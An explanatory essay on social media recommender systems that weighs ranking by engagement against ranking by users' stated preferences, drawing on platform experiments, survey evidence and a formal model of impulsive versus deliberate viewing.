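# Recommender systems that rank by what users say they want instead of what they engage with

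## How feeds are ranked, and what it means to rank by what people say

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a particular person, such as the posts in a Facebook feed or the videos on YouTube's home page. Unlike a search engine, it can work without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses news to show why this is useful, since readers cannot search for an event they do not know has happened.

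Most large social media platforms rank their feeds mainly by engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, watch, like, reply to or share each item. Over roughly the past decade, platforms have also begun asking some users whether a post was worth their time, or whether they want more like it, and letting the answers influence the ranking. Researchers have gone further and built feeds around the values that people say they hold. Supporters see these approaches as a way to serve users better than ranking by clicks does. Critics worry that whoever writes the questions and interprets the answers may end up shaping the feed around their own idea of what users ought to want.

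### From a thousand posts to one feed

*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes Facebook's system and is a good guide to the general pattern. When a user opens the app, the system gathers the posts that friends, groups and followed pages have put up since the last visit. It adds older posts that the user hasn't seen or that have since started a conversation among the user's friends, which usually brings the total to more than a thousand. The system then applies "integrity" measures (Facebook's term for its handling of problem content), and a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts, few enough for larger neural networks to process in the second or so that the feed takes to load.

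For each remaining post, the larger networks estimate how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system combines these estimates into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A final pass adds some variety so that the user does not get one video after another.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that these systems predict whether a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. They rely mostly on past behaviour because there is so much of it. Narayanan estimates that somebody who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, the individual predictions are weak. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended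 to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

The same abundance explains why engagement became the target. A company wants people to come back and see advertisements, but it can hardly trace next month's visit to one of today's posts, whereas engagement gives it feedback on every item. Narayanan therefore calls engagement a proxy for the company's larger goals, and adds that the developers know its limits.

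### The value formula

A platform's priorities enter where it merges the predictions into one score. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that the core of the calculation is typically a weighted sum, though the full version often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. In symbols:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

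Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. This sum is the value formula. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its value formula, which gave a large weight to a predicted "not interested in this tweet," according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The company, now called X, released newer code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The models are different, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

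A small invented case shows what a survey term can do. Suppose that a feed has two posts to order. One is a row about a referee's decision, and the other is a friend's explanation of how to fix a bicycle brake. The platform weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a share at 5. (The probabilities are higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable.)

| | Weight | Referee row | Brake repair |
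|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a reply | 10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a share | 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Score on engagement alone | | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Probability of answering "worth my time" | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Score with the survey term | | 1.70 | 2.00 |

When the platform ranks by engagement alone, the argument comes first because of the replies. The platform then adds a fourth prediction, the probability that the user would call the post worth their time if asked, and gives it a weight of 2. This adds 0.60 to the argument's score and 1.40 to the repair post's, so the repair post now ranks first, even though the user's predicted behaviour hasn't changed.

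But if the new weight is below 1.25, the row stays on top. So a platform can truthfully say that its ranking uses survey answers even when those answers hardly ever change what anyone sees.

### What platforms measure

The most useful vocabulary also comes from Cunningham and colleagues, a group of ten authors that includes staff of LinkedIn and Pinterest. Their paper grew out of an eight-hour workshop with 18 participants, who came from seven large content-ranking platforms, three universities and an institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. The participants debated 20 propositions that the organisers had drafted beforehand, and the authors published the results with whatever public evidence they could find, much of it from the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Jonathan Stray, a co-author, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking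 Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that they were in a sense documenting the industry's conventional wisdom, which nobody had set down publicly in such detail. The paper is therefore unusually close to practice, but the discussion was off the record, so where there is no public evidence, readers have to rely on the word of platforms that the authors cannot name.

Cunningham and colleagues sort the measurements into six classes. Engagement is what a user does with an item, including how long they watch a video or linger over a post. Retention is whether users choose to come back to the platform, which companies count in daily or monthly active users. A quality metric is a score an item has regardless of who sees it, such as a toxicity score. An item-level survey is a question about one post or video, such as whether it was worth the user's time. A user-level survey covers someone's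 experience of the platform as a whole, or their satisfaction or well-being more generally. A user control lets people change what they will see in future, for example by following an account, muting a word or pressing "see less like this".

A like is classified as engagement rather than a control because other users can see it and because it does not directly set which posts come next. "See more" and "see less" appear both as survey answers and as controls. Surveys and controls differ mainly in who initiates them. The platform runs a survey on a small random sample of users and posts, whereas a control is always available, and the people who choose to use it may be unlike other users. The X in the corner of a Facebook post is a control that hides the post and leads to fewer posts like it (Gupta, 2021, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*).

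The workshop paper also clarifies the common charge that platforms "maximise engagement" by distinguishing four ways a company can use a measurement. It can be a term in the value formula, a test that a new feature has to pass in an experiment lasting a week or two, a team's target over six to twelve months, or a goal for the whole company, like revenue. The company checks a team's progress towards its target against a holdout, a group of users kept on an older version of the system. Survey answers can be used at any of these levels, so a platform that consults surveys before it launches a feature may still sort every feed by predicted clicks.

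### Three senses of "what people want"

Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from what a person does. A stated preference is what the person says they want, for example in a survey about a post. An ideal preference is what they say they would want to want, or would choose, rather than what they usually choose.

Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommendations, described on the YouTube blog in 2021 sometimes staying up late watching random videos instead of using the site to learn a language. Watching the random videos was Goodrow's revealed preference, while learning a language was the ideal preference. If YouTube had asked about one of the videos that night, Goodrow might well have given it four stars for being funny, which would have been a stated preference in its favour.

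Stated and ideal preferences can therefore differ too, and the wording of a survey affects which of them it measures. "Was this funny?" is about the video, while "Was this worth your time?" prompts users to compare it with whatever else they could have done that evening. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, list as one drawback of engagement ranking that it can favour short-term interests over "ideal" preferences. They think thoughtful feedback from users may balance this out.

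Some researchers ask about values instead of posts. Several use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's inventory of 19 basic values, which *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 57-item questionnaire that 6,059 people in ten countries filled in. The values are arranged in a circle, where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. A feed with more Achievement will therefore tend to have less Caring, the pair that *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses as its example.

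### A short history

Ranking by what people say is in one respect older than ranking by engagement. Netflix at first recommended films that a member would probably rate highly on a five-point scale, and Narayanan notes that in 2006 it built a million-dollar contest around predicting those ratings. YouTube ranked by behaviour, and its first big correction was a move from one kind of engagement, clicks, towards another, time watched. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced the move and compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television programme because many people had flicked past it. Goodrow recalled that views immediately dropped by 20%, but YouTube reported later in 2012 that total viewing time had gone up. YouTube later added surveys. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime",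 and has trained a model to predict the ratings other viewers would give.

Facebook's best-known change came in January 2018, when it began to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands, as Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported. In a statement carried by eWeek, Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result but to find that time more valuable. Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions". Narayanan describes it as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, so Facebook still ranked posts by users' actions but changed which actions counted most.

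In May 2019, Facebook announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) that it would use "worth your time" surveys to predict which links people would find worthwhile. It extended the method to photos and videos that August. Gupta said in 2021 that engagement was still part of the formula. Most recently, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company trains a model on survey answers about Reels, Facebook's short videos, and uses its output in the value formula. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues observe that engagement signals remain the main basis of ranking across the industry.

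### Where the disagreement lies

People take four positions on these developments. Some think behaviour is the better evidence of what users want and that platforms should keep relying on it. Others want platforms to ask users and give the answers real weight. A third group is suspicious of the step between the answer and the feed, where a designer chooses the question, interprets the reply and sets its weight, so users may only have exchanged one interpreter for another. A fourth group wants users to instruct the system themselves, with sliders or in plain words, and with as little interpretation as possible. These positions can be combined, for example by favouring surveys for the many users who never touch a setting and controls for the few who do.

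Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions. The first is whether engagement-ranked feeds differ much from what users say they want. If the gap is small, surveys have little to correct. The second is whether survey answers and reports of regret are reliable, since people may misjudge how well they spent their time or give the answer that sounds respectable. The third is whether users end up better off under a redesigned feed that the platform is willing to keep. A feed could match what people say they want without making them happier, or it could please them but lose the company so much traffic that it drops the change.

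## The case for engagement as the better evidence of what people want

People who want to keep ranking by behaviour argue that what users do is better evidence of what they want than what they say. A user can tell a survey that they want more foreign news without giving anything up, but watching forty minutes of it takes time they could have spent on something else. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over declarations for this reason. Behavioural data is also plentiful and covers users who dismiss every survey, so nobody has to guess what they want from other people's answers.

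Defenders of engagement also make a moral argument. Suppose a man watches boxing clips every night but ticks a box to say he would like more documentaries. A company that cuts the boxing has decided that his answer represents him better than what he watches does. Defenders call this paternalism because the company overrules an adult's choice in favor of an answer it approves of more.

### What Netflix made of its stars

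Netflix originally used star ratings to learn what its members liked. According to Variety, Todd Yellin, its vice-president of product, told journalists in March 2017 that Netflix had at one point held more than 10 billion ratings, and that over half of its members had rated more than 50 titles. But members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, and then watched the silly films more often.

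In Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), Yellin described a member who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but would watch the Sandler film ten times as often. "What you do versus what you say you like are different things," he said. Netflix sold subscriptions and carried no advertising at the time, so it had less reason than a social network to mistake more viewing for satisfaction.

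That April the company replaced the stars with a thumbs up and a thumbs down. It also began showing a percentage match next to each title, calculated solely from the member's viewing habits, according to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. The official reason for the change was different from Yellin's. After more than a year of tests, Netflix had concluded that many members misunderstood the stars. They were used to shops and restaurant guides, where a rating feeds a public average, and didn't realise that their stars on Netflix shaped their own suggestions. Thumbs tripled the number of ratings in the tests. According to Quartz's *Netflix doesn’t care whether you think the film is good*, the company only wanted to know whether the member had liked the film.

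On that account, the stars failed at least partly because Netflix had asked a bad question. It wanted to know what members would enjoy on an ordinary weeknight, but some members rated films by how much praise they deserved. Netflix still kept using the old star ratings and asking members for their opinions. It later added a "Double Thumbs Up" for titles that a member loved, because a plain like had turned out to be too coarse.

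Yellin's example also proves less than it seems to, because a rating describes how good one viewing was, while a count of viewings describes how often somebody is in the mood for that kind of film. A person can think a harrowing documentary is a better film than a comedy and still want a documentary like that once a month and a comedy most nights. Netflix needs the count to decide how many comedies to put on that person's home page, and the ratings to decide which documentary to put beside them.

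### From clicking to coming back

The better version of the argument relies on long-run retention instead of clicks. Tom Cunningham, a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter and first author of the workshop paper on non-engagement signals, sets out the industry's reasoning in six observations in *Ranking by Engagement*. Platform leaders care most about long-run retention, and they would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a small gain in retention.

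Retention is better evidence of what people want than a click. Users click in a fraction of a second, based on a headline they haven't yet been able to check. Someone who opens the app on Thursday after using it from Monday to Wednesday has had a chance to notice if the feed wasted their time.

In two long experiments described by Cunningham and colleagues, ranking for quality reduced engagement at first but raised it later. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, mostly by dropping its penalties for clickbait and for sites that exist to carry advertisements. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (single showings of a post to a user). After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three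 weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a holdout group without the change.

If a company waits long enough, users' later behaviour can correct what it inferred from their earlier behaviour. As a defender of engagement will point out, neither company needed users to say that clickbait was bad for them, because users showed it by gradually leaving. But YouTube's staff first had to decide what counted as trashy.

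Participants in the workshop also thought that effortful actions predict retention better than easy ones. For instance, they ranked a long comment above a short one, and gave weight to bookmarking a post or following its author. This fits the original argument, since the more effort a choice takes, the more it should reveal about what someone wants. But the argument then gives rather weak support to much of what a feed measures, such as a three-second pause over a photograph, which takes about as little effort as answering a survey.

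Cunningham writes that the most engaging content on many platforms is often clickbait, spam, scams and misinformation, but separates this low-quality content from what the essay calls sensitive content, such as nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech. Low-quality content tends to drive users away, while sensitive content tends to keep them. Platforms that have asked users about sensitive content have often been disappointed to get fairly positive answers.

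That is a problem for anyone who expects surveys to clean up a feed, and it lends some support to the charge of paternalism. According to Cunningham, platforms dislike sensitive content because it upsets advertisers, regulators and the press, but they don't want to be seen removing it. They therefore reduce it indirectly where they can, and prefer to justify doing so by citing retention or what users want. A sceptic could fairly suspect that some survey-based ranking is another way to reduce sensitive content without being seen to remove it.

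Cunningham admits that the evidence on this point is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

### Taking the algorithm away

Much of the experimental evidence for engagement ranking comes from comparing it with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Several platforms told the workshop that they had kept groups of users on such feeds for long periods. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less, and the gap lasted for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues also collected the results that are public:

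| Platform | Feed that replaced the usual one | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Partly chronological | Time spent down 3% after 10 days and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Partly chronological | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Partly chronological | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, holdout begun in 2016 | Chronological | About 38% fewer impressions a day |

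The 2020 figures come from a study that Andrew Guess and other academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the US election campaign and published in 2023. The Facebook results suggest that short tests understate the loss. A company that stopped after ten days would have seen only a small dip, but the longer experiment found that users spent a fifth less time on Facebook.

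The most detailed experiment of this kind took place without the platform's help. In 2023, X let people choose between a "For you" tab, which the algorithm ranks, and a chronological "Following" tab. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues worked with the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of gaining and losing the algorithm.

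People who gained the algorithmic feed used X more, scoring 0.14 SD higher on a combined measure of engagement than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Engagement fell by 0.06 SD among people who lost the algorithm, which could be chance. The direction matches the platforms' own experiments, but both effects are small.

The political results were similarly lopsided. Gaining the algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, on an index of all the questions. For example, 25% of those who switched to it called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change. Losing the algorithm had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, and Guess and colleagues had found none on Facebook and Instagram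 either.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. They collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The increase was clearest in follows of conservative political activists. Followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so the algorithm can still affect what people see after they turn it off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The researchers caution that people who had picked the chronological tab beforehand may differ from other users in ways the study couldn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

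These follows are a problem for the idea that behaviour reveals what people want. Following an account is a deliberate act, which the workshop participants thought the most informative kind, yet some of these people would not have done it on the other feed. Perhaps the algorithm introduced them to accounts that they turned out to like, or perhaps it created part of the taste that it then measured. A record of who followed whom would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require finding out whether the users were glad of the new accounts, most obviously by asking them.

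### What Americans say about algorithmic feeds

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans in a 2026 poll preferred a chronological feed and 26% preferred an algorithmic one, but the heaviest users of social media preferred the algorithmic feed by 44% to 38%. Defenders of engagement can cite both results. The public says it wants a kind of feed that people use less when they get it, and the heaviest users, who prefer the algorithm, have the most experience of feeds.

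Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the keenest users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. Some people may also use algorithmic feeds more because they already like them.

Age complicates the comparison further. In January 2025, YouGov found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. In the same poll, 43% of the under-30s, but only 13% of older adults, said they spent at least five hours a day on social media. Much of heavy users' preference for algorithmic feeds may therefore reflect their age. On X, where users could switch between the two feeds with one tap, participants who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment used the site slightly more often than the rest.

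The form of the question also matters. In an earlier YouGov poll that covered each system separately, 76% of respondents called chronological ordering a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic ordering. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of them approved of both. A poll that makes people pick one hides that overlap, which is a reason to be careful with stated preferences about "the algorithm" in general. In an item-level survey, users are at least judging a post they have just seen.

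### Why more use need not mean more benefit

A feed might contain an argument about a referee's decision and a friend's explanation of how to fix a bicycle brake. A user who sees the explanation first may read it, close the app and fix the bicycle. If the argument comes first, the same user may spend half an hour replying to strangers. Ranking by time spent or replies would favour the argument. Ranking by retention might favour either post, because the user could come back grateful for the advice or curious to see who had replied.

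Retention figures therefore reveal some of the mistakes that come from relying on clicks, because they show when people have become fed up enough to leave. But they cannot distinguish someone who returns because they enjoy the feed from someone who returns out of habit, or because their football team arranges its matches on Facebook. Economists have built formal models of users with conflicting preferences, in which a person can keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off.

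In the X experiment, people who gained the algorithm used the site more, but neither they nor the people who lost it showed a significant change in well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 SD, which is too little for most experiments to detect. The extra use may therefore have benefited people, but the participants' own reports don't provide evidence that it did.

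Three-quarters of participants in the X study had been on the algorithmic feed, but X puts people there unless they choose otherwise. The argument for behaviour rests on choices requiring people to give something up, and staying on the default requires nothing. By that standard, the quarter who had actively picked the chronological tab gave clearer evidence of their preference than the rest, who may never have thought about it. (Among all Twitter users, the share who opted out of the algorithmic feed was smaller, between 1% and 10% according to research from 2022.) A defender can reasonably reply that switching takes one tap, so people who strongly disliked the default would have left it, but this is less convincing for people who only mildly disliked it.

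### Why a chronological feed is a poor stand-in

Even if use perfectly measured benefit, the chronological experiments would provide little evidence about ranking by stated preferences, because none of them tested it and a choice between two options shows only which of the two a person prefers.

A chronological feed ignores nearly all the information that a ranking system uses. It gives the most space to whoever posts most often, and it places a close friend's news below a shop's advertisement if the shop posted later. On X, it also leaves out posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. The studies compared chronological feeds with the platforms' full ranking systems, which also weigh the quality of posts. This probably explains why the chronological feeds were in some ways worse. The share of impressions from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram in the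 2020 study, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in Twitter's holdout.

Cunningham and colleagues also caution that the test feeds were typically not purely chronological, since they kept some quality filters and rules for variety. They add that the experiments changed only what the viewers saw. Almost everyone else still had a ranked feed, so the experiments did not show how people would post if that changed.

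Twitter's 38% is best read as the difference between its full ranking system and very little ranking. It shows that platforms could not switch to newest-first without losing traffic. A feed built on survey answers, however, would keep the predictions, the personalisation and the filters, and would change only part of what the system predicts. Milli and colleagues ran a much closer test of such a feed when they compared Twitter users' engagement-ranked feeds with the posts those users said they wanted.

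### How the defenders can answer

A defender of engagement can concede most of this and still hold that engagement is the better evidence of what people want. If a feed ranked by survey answers serves people better, they should come back to it more, and a long experiment will show it. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with better long-term retention. The defender can accept such a model as another way of predicting behaviour and still judge it by what people do.

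The main disagreement is over what it means when a survey-based feed loses users. Defenders of engagement data take the loss as evidence that people preferred the old feed, while critics may think the old feed had kept people who would rather have been elsewhere. Retention figures are consistent with both explanations, so settling the question would require other evidence, such as what the departed users say or what they do with the time.

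The charge of paternalism is also harder to sustain given how platforms choose their weights. A company could in principle use retention data to decide how much a reply should count relative to a like, but according to the workshop paper, this is a difficult statistical problem with no agreed solution. It would require many large, long experiments, so a company can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Historical data are more plentiful, but users who reply a lot differ from other users in ways that bias the estimates. The choice of weights therefore depends heavily on staff judgement. On X, posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, and no user had asked for that reduction.

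So somebody's judgement shapes an engagement-ranked feed too. Defenders of engagement ranking can still argue that retention lets the company find out when that judgement is wrong. If YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos had failed, the company would have seen it in the viewing figures. A company has no comparable warning if it ranks by its own reading of what users ideally want and explains away every fall in use as a side effect of improvement.

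## The case for asking users

Defenders of engagement and people who want platforms to ask users agree that what users say and what they do often conflict, but they disagree about why. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) gives two possible explanations. Some people don't understand their own tastes, and a recommender will serve them well if it goes by what they do instead of what they say. Others want to change what they do, and recommendations based on their past behaviour will only reinforce it.

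Behavioural records alone don't show which explanation is right. Ekstrand and Willemsen give an example from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure, whether members watched films, was the same for a member who got a lot out of the service and one who was addicted to it.

Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that behavioural data usually produces better recommendations than ratings do, and they don't want to abandon it. They are interested in the exceptions, such as someone who wants to eat healthier food, or to read fewer of the posts that they open only to get angry. One system they describe orders ways to save energy by difficulty, from turning off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and recommends ones the person can manage. A system that only predicted what the person would do next could not help in this way, because the person wants to change what they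 do.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes the conflict as one between "wants", which are more rewarding now, and "shoulds", which are more rewarding in the long run. An algorithm mostly learns people's wants because it observes what they choose in the moment, not what they had hoped to choose or what they thought of the choice afterwards.

Choices also depend on the setting. If employees save more when pension contributions come out of future pay rises than out of current pay, an algorithm trained on the first scheme will infer that people like to save, while one trained on the second will infer that they don't. Similarly, the X users who never left the default tab may have stayed because it was the default, not because they preferred it.

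Even so, Morewedge and colleagues reject replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people know they prefer nachos to salad but often can't explain why. They would rather have platforms use both and compare them to see where they differ.

### Films that people mean to watch

Some of the best evidence of this conflict predates social media feeds. *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) describes a laboratory experiment in which people chose films to watch either immediately or later. It compared choices of "vices", which offer a small reward now but a large downside later, with choices of "virtues", which have a small downside now but a large reward later. People choosing a film to watch immediately were more likely to pick a vice.

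Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among paying customers. Quickflix, an Australian company, posted DVDs to subscribers from a list each of them had drawn up. Those on the most popular plan could keep three discs at a time for as long as they liked without a late fee. Subscribers therefore chose films for the list in advance, but decided which disc to play on the evening itself. The researchers couldn't see what people watched, so they used each disc's return date.

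The data covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006. Scores that 145 American volunteers had given in an earlier project determined where each film fell on a scale from "should" to "want". The same customer kept "should" films, such as documentaries, significantly longer than "want" films, such as action films. Customers were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of their rental order if the first was more of a "should" film than the second.

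This second effect was small. The probability of a reversal rose by 1.3% from a baseline of 12%, so even if the increase is in percentage points, the probability only reached 13.3%. Also, nobody asked the customers which films they felt they ought to watch; the scores came from strangers in another country.

A defender of engagement could also say that a long delay isn't always a failure of will, since a sensible person might keep a three-hour documentary until they had a free evening. Milkman and colleagues reply that customers would have had no reason to shorten a sensible delay, yet the difference shrank as the same customers gained experience. Their reply is reasonable, but it also suggests that people can partly correct the problem themselves without a redesign.

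This study was about DVDs that Quickflix sent to customers by post, but Morewedge and colleagues cite it for the claim that Netflix users fill their lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. The Quickflix customers didn't follow their own plans when choosing among films they had picked themselves. The study is therefore good evidence that people have conflicting preferences, but it doesn't show that a ranking algorithm makes the conflict worse.

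### A model of a divided user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give a mathematical account of how an algorithm could do so. (All three also co-wrote the Morewedge paper, so the two works are not independent.) They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

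The platform in their model aims only to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, not from greed.

Each user has two decision-makers, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 deliberates and looks ahead. The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

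- v̄ is the average value of a video to the deliberating side, as long as that side still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing during that time.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the deliberating side wants another.
- p is the probability that a video pulls the user straight on to the next one, whatever the deliberating side thinks. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes people want more.

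A session has two phases. In the first, the deliberating side is still interested and gains v̄ − W from each video on average. If it wants another video with probability q each time, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. In the second, the deliberating side has had enough, but the user can leave only when a video fails to keep them watching. This takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average. The user gains nothing from each of these videos and loses W, because they could have been doing something else.

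Adding the two phases gives the formulas for a user who visits the platform:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user's deliberating side also decides whether to open the app, and it knows how sessions usually go. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away, and both the session length and the benefit are zero.

Greater moreishness raises the first formula and lowers the second. Suppose that a video is worth 2 to the user, that the alternative is worth 1, and that q is 0.9, so the user wants to watch ten videos on average. The platform then tries out more and more moreish videos of the same value:

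| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Videos beyond what the user wanted | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (a visit would last 21.5) | 0 | 0 (a visit would cost 1.5) |

The platform observes only the number of videos watched, so each change looks successful until the last one, when the user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises session length always leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, the maximum is 20 videos, at p = 10/11.

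Suppose instead the platform had made its videos interesting for longer, without making them moreish. If q were 13/14 and p were 0, sessions would again last 14 videos, but the user's benefit would be 14 instead of 6. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of the two changes it has made.

### What retention would reveal

Retention, which defenders of engagement will say large platforms care about more than session length, collapses only in the last row of the table. The user keeps coming back whether the benefit is 10 or 1. In the basic model, a return visit shows that using the platform is better than not using it, but not how much better the feed could be.

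Retention is more informative when users differ, because those with better alternatives leave first. Take a second user with the same tastes but a better alternative, worth 1.5. At p = 0.5 this user still gains a little from visiting, but at p = 0.8 a visit would leave them worse off by 1, so they stop coming. Meanwhile, the average session among the remaining users rises from 11 videos to 14. A company that looks only at active users will see an improvement and miss the departures that show something is wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching for longer sessions combined with fewer users.

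### When engagement is a good guide

Despite the potato chip example, raising engagement can also help users in this model. If p is 0 and the platform improves its videos by raising both q and v̄, sessions lengthen and users benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed that maximises engagement differs from the feed that is best for the user, with each strictly better on its own measure, the engaging feed must be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item, or both.

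The second possibility doesn't require users to be impulsive or act against their better judgement. Someone who needs to fix a bicycle brake may watch ten videos when two good ones would have been enough. If the good videos are worth 6 each, the videos in the long series are worth 1.5 each, and the user's time is worth 1 per video, the user gains 10 from watching the two good videos but only 5 from watching the series. The series still gets more engagement.

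It follows that engagement is a good proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. The paper puts a limit on what users can lose in that case. If moreishness never exceeds m, and the average value of the available content always lies within d of some figure v₀, then a platform that maximises engagement costs the user at most

2dT + m(v₀ + d)/(1 − m)

where T is the expected session length on the feed that is best for the user. With m = 0.1, d = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and sessions of ten videos, the loss is at most about 1.2. But on a large platform, which carries everything from lectures to videos of people falling over, it is hard to believe that all content has nearly the same value.

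Some moreishness can be good for users, because a video that grips the impulsive side is often more enjoyable for the deliberating side too. Suppose that in the first example a video's value rises with its moreishness, from 2 at p = 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The user's benefit then peaks at 14.7 when p is about 0.68, compared with 10 if the platform removes everything moreish. A platform that maximises session length would go on to p = 0.95, where the benefit falls to zero. The platform should therefore aim for the level of moreishness that benefits users most, which it can't identify from engagement figures.

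### What a few answers could add

Since survey answers are scarce, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check how far a platform can trust its engagement data. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to raise satisfaction in surveys, the platform can keep using that data. If they tend to lower it, the platform should rely on the data less. Satisfaction that rises with session length up to a point and then declines suggests content that is valuable but moreish.

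A platform could also ask users how much time they had wanted to spend. In the first example, a user who wanted to watch 10 videos but watched 14 has watched four too many. This excess equals p/(1 − p), so p must be 0.8. Regretted consumption would therefore measure moreishness. The authors warn against simply minimising it, however, because people who never open the app also have no regretted consumption.

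Designers can learn something similar without a survey. If many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, their deliberating side had probably already had enough. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. But Kleinberg and colleagues say that these conclusions rest partly on the designer's intuition about what each feature does.

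### Where a critic can reject the model

The model treats the deliberating side's preferences as the user's actual preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a perspective they have adopted, and anyone who doubts that people have one "true" set of preferences can reject it.

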